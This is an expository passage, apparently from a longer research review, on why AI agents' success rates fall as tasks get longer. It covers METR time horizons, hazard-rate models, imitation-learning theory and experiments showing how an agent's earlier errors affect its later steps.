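However, his argument does not require errors to be independent. Let e be the chance that the next token takes the text outside the correct answers, given that everything so far is correct. The chance of a correct answer is the product of 1 − e over all the tokens, even if errors are correlated. This product shrinks exponentially, as his argument requires, if e always stays above some fixed level, however much correct text there already is. If e falls fast enough as the text goes on, the product can level off well above zero, as it did for the agent with safe and risky runs.

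Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that e does fall for most tokens. A small share of tokens, roughly 5% to 10% in the studies they cite, depends on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge. These key tokens include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic. The others mostly follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, and they become easier to predict as the text grows. With n tokens, of which k are key, this gives two error rates:

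P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If every token in a 1,000-token text had a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole text would be correct about 4 times in 100,000. If only 90 key tokens carried that risk and the rest carried none, it would be correct about 40% of the time.

This is a big improvement, but success still decays exponentially if key tokens are always 9% of the text. Doubling the length would double k and cut the success rate to 16%. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler curve by supposing that k grows more slowly than the text. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n. If k stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of critical decisions, success stops falling too. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the evidence they cite is mostly about how few tokens matter, not about how that number changes with length. They also describe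 the share of key tokens as "small and stable", which would imply that k grows in proportion to n. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a shorter reply to LeCun in the discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* on the online forum LessWrong. "Inner monologue works," he wrote. A language model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance that its answer is wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

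Whether this refutes LeCun depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If it means writing something false, a later correction can bring the text back into the set, so (1 − e)ⁿ doesn't give the chance of a correct final answer. If it means making a mistake that can't be corrected later, the product of the 1 − e terms still holds, but e may be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and the formula alone doesn't show how small. Miranda therefore proposes an experiment in which a program checks the language model's work so that the model can go back and try again. Researchers would see whether success falls with length as (1 − e)ⁿ or as it would if some errors were repaired.

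Some theorists still assume that errors are never repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer, and assumes that further tokens never bring it closer. The paper suggests that for code the distance could be the number of failed tests. The assumption makes sense for a program written in one go, but a coding agent can run the tests, see which fail and edit the program until they pass. The accounts agent is in between, since it can correct a ledger entry but may get no signal that the entry is wrong.

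One participant in the LessWrong discussion accepted Branwen's point but still saw a problem. He argued that if a language model writes at all differently from people, the differences add up, and a long enough text will be unlike anything a person would have written. The model then has to continue a kind of text that was not in its training data. Another participant replied that an unlikely text can still make perfect sense. The first participant gave the example of a chess game in which GPT-4 played legally for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves. He expected language models to do best where their training data contained plenty of mistakes followed by corrections, as with grammar, and worst where people do their thinking in private. By the end, though, he was "less and less convinced" that the models were doomed.

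### What happens when a learner copies an expert

His worry came from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. It copies the driver almost perfectly, but then drifts a little towards the verge. No recording shows what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the middle.

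Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of mistakes a learner makes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert would meet, and T the number of steps. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, a run would contain about Tε of them. But a mistake can put the learner in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run, where it may go wrong at every step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so the total can be as high as T²ε.

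With an ε of 0.1%, a learner whose mistakes are independent makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. A learner that gets every step wrong after its first mistake averages 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, nearly four times as many. Both learners have an 82% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. Ross and Bagnell's result concerns the expected number of mistakes in a run, which can grow with the square of the run's length even when the chance of a perfect run follows pᵗ.

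T²ε is a worst case, but some problems reach it, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found the same quadratic growth in error when language models generate text. It also found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts the next token, largely fails to reflect this growth because it averages over single steps.

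Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner tries the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner got into. The trainers add these answers to the data, retrain the learner and repeat. The learner driver thus finds out what to do at the edge of the road. The extra cost is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner gets into and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

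If an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to T. But a mistake that even an expert couldn't undo may ruin all the remaining steps, and then u can be as large as T and the loss can grow with the square of T. DAgger also needs an expert to answer questions throughout training, which can be expensive.

For years researchers thought the quadratic growth in error was a weakness of simply copying recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it depends partly on how the learner is trained. Earlier analyses scored each action as right or wrong. Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train language models to predict text. It penalises a learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual action. They proved that, with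 enough complete recordings, training with this loss limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and that this limit need not get worse as runs get longer.

If a run of T steps has a 1% chance of any departure, and a departure can spoil at most the whole run, the average loss is at most 1% of T, which is 1 step in a run of 100 and 2 steps in a run of 200. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, because the error rate per step has to fall as runs get longer to keep the risk for a whole run at 1%. Foster and colleagues showed when training achieves that. If only success on the whole task counts, the average loss doesn't grow with length at this fixed risk.

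They also trained programs to copy experts at controlling a simulated walking robot and playing an Atari game. The programs did no worse on longer tasks, and in the Atari game they did slightly better. Task length also made little difference in simplified tests with text, though those results were less clear.

Their proof assumes that the learner can in principle copy the expert exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's behaviour varies and every step counts towards the score, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length. The recordings must also be of the whole task, so the result doesn't cover an agent that has learned from short tasks and then has to do a long one.

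The first condition is doubtful for language models, which learn from text by millions of people. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it fails, ordinary training can pick a model that gets further from the target as the text gets longer, even if the best available model would stay close at any length. They proved that every training method that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness to some degree. Other methods avoid it in principle but take too much computation to be practical.

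These theorems are about copying, but developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good results. Sinha and colleagues note that this can teach a model to correct its earlier mistakes rather than add to them. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning lets the model practise in situations its own errors created, but it needs a reliable way to score the result instead of an expert. If the scoring program accepted a wrong ledger entry, an accounts agent would learn little about fixing it.

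## Do measured success rates follow this pattern?

Constant, falling and rising hazard rates each predict a different curve of success against task length. Most attempts to tell them apart use measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to complete the task.

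### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain that the set METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. People typically made about four attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

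An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more able agent has a higher α, and β determines how steeply p falls each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero. GPT-4, a model from 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes.

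A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can count as a task of many hours, because each fix exposes a new problem. Much of the month-end reconciliation would not count as long, since separate agents could handle separate invoices. A long horizon is therefore poor evidence that one agent will get through 400 invoices without an error.

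### Where the estimates stand

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. METR then measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that figure literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

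The original horizons were based on too few long tasks. Most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. If an agent succeeds at most of them, its success curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and a few results can move that point a long way. The human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, estimates how much errors in the human completion times could affect the horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an opposite bias that inflates the horizons, because its contractors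 know less about the code than an employee would and so take longer. The time it takes for horizons to double is much less sensitive to these errors than the horizons themselves, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to the news site The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

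The models did worse where success depended on judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the published horizons are far too long for real work. He calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated the METR side of the comparison from an index of other benchmarks, so the ratios are not between two direct measurements. Still, one would expect a gap in that direction, since METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

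### Ord's constant hazard and Hamilton's falling one

In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that METR's results fit a constant hazard rate. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. He offered this as the simplest assumption, to be kept unless evidence emerged against it.

Gus Hamilton found some in January 2026. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when a risk may change over time:

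S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes with length. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises with length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. When k is 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about a quarter every time the length doubles.

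Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for the people who had attempted the same tasks. Ord changed his mind within two weeks because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

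The change matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes. For a Weibull curve, the 99% horizon is

960 × (ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5)^(1/k) minutes

The ratio of logarithms is the same 1/69 as before, so the 99% horizon at a constant hazard is 960 ÷ 69, or about 14 minutes. If k is 0.6, the divisor is 69 to the power of 1.67, or about 1,160, and the 99% horizon is 50 seconds. The same calculation gives the other rows:

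| Success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 minutes | 9 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 53 hours | 61 hours | 118 hours |

A falling hazard gives a higher success rate than a constant one on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and a lower rate on shorter tasks. All three curves pass through 50% at 16 hours, so a hazard that ends lower has to start higher.

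METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, or slightly better, but the two curves differ greatly for short tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is twenty times as long on METR's curve. If that ratio held for the 16-hour agent, its 99% horizon would be about 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

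99% horizons would be hard to measure. METR declines to publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would depend heavily on a few broken ones. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its scoring program, even a perfect agent can't exceed 99%. The Weibull curve also isn't believable at the extremes. With the human k of 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 0.6 seconds.

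### Does the hazard fall during a run?

Ord's title makes a claim about what happens as a task goes on, but METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Analysts therefore estimate the hazard by comparing tasks of different lengths.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 70% of two-hour tasks. An analyst infers that 20% of runs fail in the first hour and another 10% fail in the second. Since 80% of runs reach the second hour, the hazard seems to fall from 20% to 12.5%. This inference is valid only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as risky as a complete one-hour task, and nobody has checked what the agent was doing in either hour.

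A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as the mixture of safe and risky runs did. Any Weibull curve with k below 1 is equivalent to a mixture of constant hazards. An agent whose risk never changed during a run could therefore produce a k of 0.6 if some tasks were riskier for it than others.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Whether it finishes a two-hour task therefore depends much more on the task than on luck along the way. An agent that always fails a task may lack a necessary skill, which is a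 different problem from an accumulation of small errors.

Task length is also confounded with difficulty. If longer tasks are harder per hour, the hazard will appear to rise, and if they contain more routine work, it will appear to fall. For example, Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 models with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one.

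Nguyen and Fithian's curve fits neither a constant hazard nor a steadily falling one. At a constant hazard, an agent that completed 70% of 2-minute tasks would complete fewer than 1% of 30-minute tasks. On their curve the two rates would be close, so the apparent hazard drops almost to zero at 2 minutes and rises again at 30. The 2-minute and 30-minute tasks that METR happened to choose were probably about equally hard for AIs, since it is hard to see why an agent's attention or memory would produce this pattern. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a tenfold jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

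The values of k support the same conclusion. Ord notes that k changed little as models improved, while λ accounted for the progress. If k measured how well an agent settles into a task or recovers from its mistakes, better agents would probably have a different k, so k looks more like a property of the tasks. Ord was surprised by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. This suggested a k closer to the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other models, and he wondered whether the data were too noisy.

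People's lower k seems to count against this reading, because they attempted the same tasks. But the analysis compares people's success rates with task lengths that come from people's successful attempts. Stronger people may also have attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler suggests but could not test without more data from METR. That would raise human success rates on long tasks and lower k even if no individual became more reliable as the work went on.

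So the hazard does fall as METR's tasks get longer, even if it doesn't fall during a single run. Extrapolating from an agent's results on short tasks with a constant hazard will therefore underestimate its success rate on long ones.

### Khanal's 396 tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that success falls faster than it would under a constant hazard. Khanal, Tao and Zhou wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 to 120 minutes, and longer. Ten models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 runs. All ten had openly available weights, and the strongest were DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

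In the basic harness, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% as tasks got longer, then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest. The models' ranking also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air was the best of the ten on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but scored 66.7% on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on the shortest tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but Llama was 20 percentage points ahead on the longest.

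Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit. They divided each task into three to six subtasks, weighted by importance, and added up the weights of those the agent completed correctly. They call the result the graceful degradation score. It varied a good deal by type of work:

| Type of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
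| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Part of the explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because an agent can read a long file in one step, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If each step carries some risk of failure, the agent should be much more likely to succeed at the document task.

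The number of steps can't be the whole explanation. In the study's examples, a software task takes 8 to 15 steps in the second group and 15 to 25 in the third, yet the average software score hardly changed between those groups. The big drop came earlier, between fixing a single bug and reworking several functions at once.

### Variance, meltdowns and memory

The study introduces two more measures, and both are less informative than they look. One is the variance amplification factor, which is the variance in success between longer tasks (over 30 minutes) divided by the variance between shorter ones. The four best models had factors of 2.37 to 2.60, and the other six had 1.26 or less. Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability and recommend preferring models that combine it with high success on long tasks.

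They rightly explain that a model which nearly always fails has little variance left to amplify. But a success rate near 100% also leaves little variance, because the variance of a success-or-failure outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. The factor therefore follows almost entirely from the two success rates. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded 93.9% of the time on shorter tasks and 83.2% on longer ones. Dividing the variance on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones gives a factor of 2.4, against a reported 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, the same calculation gives the reported 1.26. A model that succeeded 94% of the time at every length would score about 1, so following the advice would mean marking it down for being consistent.

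The other measure tries to detect meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. It uses the entropy of the last five tool calls, which measures how evenly they are spread over different tools. A meltdown is reported when the entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. DeepSeek V3 had meltdowns in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. No other model exceeded 4% in any group of tasks. These two models also had the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns.

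The apparent paradox may arise only because the two models use a wider variety of tools. The entropy of five calls exceeds 1.711 bits only if they include at least four different tools. A coding agent that lists a folder, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests has used four, so the detector can report a meltdown when the agent is working normally. An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses the looping it should catch. Testing this would mean comparing the detector's reports with meltdowns that people have labelled by hand, which Khanal and colleagues leave to future work.

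The second harness let an agent write notes to itself and showed the model all of them again at every step. This memory did not raise any model's partial-credit score on tasks over 30 minutes. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, although they class a loss of 0.03 as harm for two models and as no effect for another. The clearly larger losses were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5, 0.13 for Mistral 24B, 0.08 for Qwen3 30B and 0.06 for Mistral Nemo.

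They blame the overhead, since writing notes uses up steps and the accumulating notes take up space in the context window. The set-up made this overhead significant because each run had a fixed allowance of steps and of 120,000 input tokens, and the model used some of those tokens to reread its notes at every step. The experiment is good evidence against adding a simple notepad when steps and tokens are tightly limited. It didn't test memory that an agent consults only when needed, or notes that replace older text instead of adding to it.

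### Did success fall faster than a constant hazard allows?

To support their claim of faster decline, Khanal and colleagues assume that tasks in the second group need about twice as many steps as the shortest tasks, and those in the third about four times as many. If the hazard is constant, a model's success rate in the second group should then be the square of its rate on the shortest tasks, and its rate in the third should be the fourth power. They cite two cases where the rate was lower than predicted, Mistral Nemo in the second group and Qwen3 30B in the third.

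The same test on the other models gives a different picture. Six of the ten fell below the prediction in the second group, one of them by a fraction of a point, but only two did in the third. If the longest tasks need eight times as many steps, which continues the doubling, all ten models beat the prediction there. Four of them are enough to show the pattern (predicted success first, then measured):

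| Model | Up to 5 minutes (measured) | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86%, 93% | 74%, 85% | 55%, 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57%, 48% | 33%, 22% | 11%, 34% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54%, 53% | 30%, 63% | 9%, 56% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29%, 12% | 8%, 12% | 0.7%, 8% |

The average rose slightly from the third group to the fourth, which a constant hazard could not produce. Overall, the results show an early drop, then a slower decline than a constant hazard predicts. This agrees with METR's data and is open to the same doubts, because here too the longer tasks are different tasks from the shorter ones.

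The study attributes the supposed faster decline to correlated errors, arguing that an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick to it. Agents may well do that, but at a given average error rate, correlated errors would raise the success rate, as the example of safe and risky runs showed.

A formula in the paper's appendix implies the opposite, but it is wrong even for two-step tasks. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of error, and both go wrong in 2% of runs, twice as often as if the errors were independent. Then 18% of runs contain at least one error and the other 82% succeed, but the formula gives a maximum success rate of about 81.1%.

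The effect of clustering can be large. In an earlier benchmark that the paper quotes, GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt, and 25% on all eight attempts. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have completed only 2% of the tasks all eight times.

Khanal and colleagues make a similar mistake in their main practical advice, which is to break long tasks into short ones and restart the agent at each boundary. They calculate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% on the longest tasks to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But the whole task succeeds only if every piece does. At 92.9% per piece, the chance of that is 86% with two pieces, 74% with four, and 55% with eight, which is well below the rate DeepSeek achieved on whole tasks. Splitting a task helps reliably only if something checks each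 piece and repeats the ones that failed.

The study's last piece of evidence for correlated errors is that runs failed early more often on long tasks. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues see this as a characteristic sign of errors that lead to more errors. They could be right if the first subtask is itself long, but it could equally be that the longest tasks are harder from the start, and these runs failed before many small errors had time to build up.

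## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

To tell whether an agent's risk of error changes during a run, researchers have to score individual steps, because success rates on tasks of different lengths aren't enough. Ideally, they also alter what the model has already written to see how it continues. Sinha and colleagues did both, using a task so simple that almost any failure would come from a mistake in carrying it out.

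### Keeping a running sum

The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and states the new total. If the first two words are "drive" (12) and "alone" (−5), the correct answers are 12 and then 7. The task doesn't test knowledge or planning, because the dictionary provides the numbers and the sequence of words provides the plan.

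Sinha and colleagues first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Larger models went longer before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made one within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, 86% of its runs would still have been free of errors at that point. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers.

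Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't make every later turn count as wrong, so the decline means the models made new mistakes more and more often.

### A long history or a faulty one?

The models might have got worse because the context window held more text, or because some of that text was wrong. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the history's length. If accuracy drops further when the history contains more errors, the errors must also be lowering it.

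Both causes mattered. Larger models coped better with length, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in their history rose, so greater size did not solve self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that one mistake makes the next more likely because of how language models learn. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a long list of wrong sums, that may be with another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples, so a model that is better at this may also be more prone to repeating errors.

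Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns, though, because that figure counts only runs without errors. The effect matters for work like the month-end accounts, where an agent can carry on after a wrong entry and make more.

### What removed the effect

Earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. With this "thinking" switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

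Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the model's tendency to continue patterns in its context. The benefit may also come from the software, which deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn independently. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in context, so they could recalculate the total. An accounts agent often can't do this, since the invoices behind an earlier balance may no longer be in its context window.

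An experiment with a different task complicates the second explanation. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. This took 196 tool calls in a fixed order, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of them got it right. Another 71 runs produced nothing, including some that the researchers had aborted. When the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at each turn, the success rate fell sharply. Deleting old reasoning therefore can't be a general remedy, because a model may need it to keep track of where it is in the task.

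Errors may also carry over within a model's reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes how reasoning models reuse their own wrong intermediate results, which is one reason their first solution to a problem is often better than their later ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that 3.1% of reasoning steps contained an error when the previous step was correct, and 8.9% when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, and some of it would arise because hard problems cause several errors in the same piece of reasoning. But Sinha and colleagues planted their errors in the answers from earlier turns, so their result doesn't show that a thinking model is unaffected by a mistake it made a few lines earlier.

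Hiding old turns was the most effective remedy for models without trained reasoning. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing was less successful. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

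### Repeating an error and inheriting one

A mistake can also harm later steps without making the model more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process, again without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It got the count right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

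Serval then changed one count, around step 100, to a value that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right value within one or two steps. Under the scoring rule of the running-sum experiment, the model made no new mistakes, because it added one correctly each time. The way to fix this kind of error is to correct the number. Hiding old turns would not help if the latest turn still contained a wrong count.

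The risk of error can also rise without an earlier mistake causing it. In the ledger, the chance of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Late in the run, the model was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 records earlier, but it struggled with codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could appear only late. It also mistook new codes for old ones more often. An agent checking for duplicate invoices would be more likely to make a mistake on invoice 400 than on invoice 4 simply because there are more invoices to confuse it with. Serval also inserted an irrelevant passage before every record, which made the previously faultless count go wrong in all 20 runs.

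Errors are much more strongly correlated in real agent work than in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 recorded runs in which people had labeled the wrong steps (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026). In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

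Differences between runs could produce these figures even if one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of being wrong in 7% of runs and a 1% chance in the other 93%, regardless of earlier mistakes. Across all runs, the next step would still be wrong about 40% of the time after a wrong step and about 3% of the time after a correct one.

Rahman and colleagues found some further evidence that the errors are connected. They had an AI judge read each run and decide whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. This suggests that the consequences of mistakes accumulate over a run, but it doesn't show that agents become more error-prone. An agent's next five commands may all fail only because it installed the wrong version of a program.

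Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks, using other researchers' notes on what had gone wrong. They estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that judging steps in such tasks is subjective. In some cases, the agent kept repeating an action that had not worked, which may have been imitation of its earlier steps or just a failure to find an alternative.

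### Early assumptions in conversations

In a conversation, the first mistake is often a guess. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that a user would normally state in one message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting may keep that answer, even though the correct answer is five hours.

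Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. Models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models' best attempts got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi attribute this mainly to models proposing a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on what they have written.

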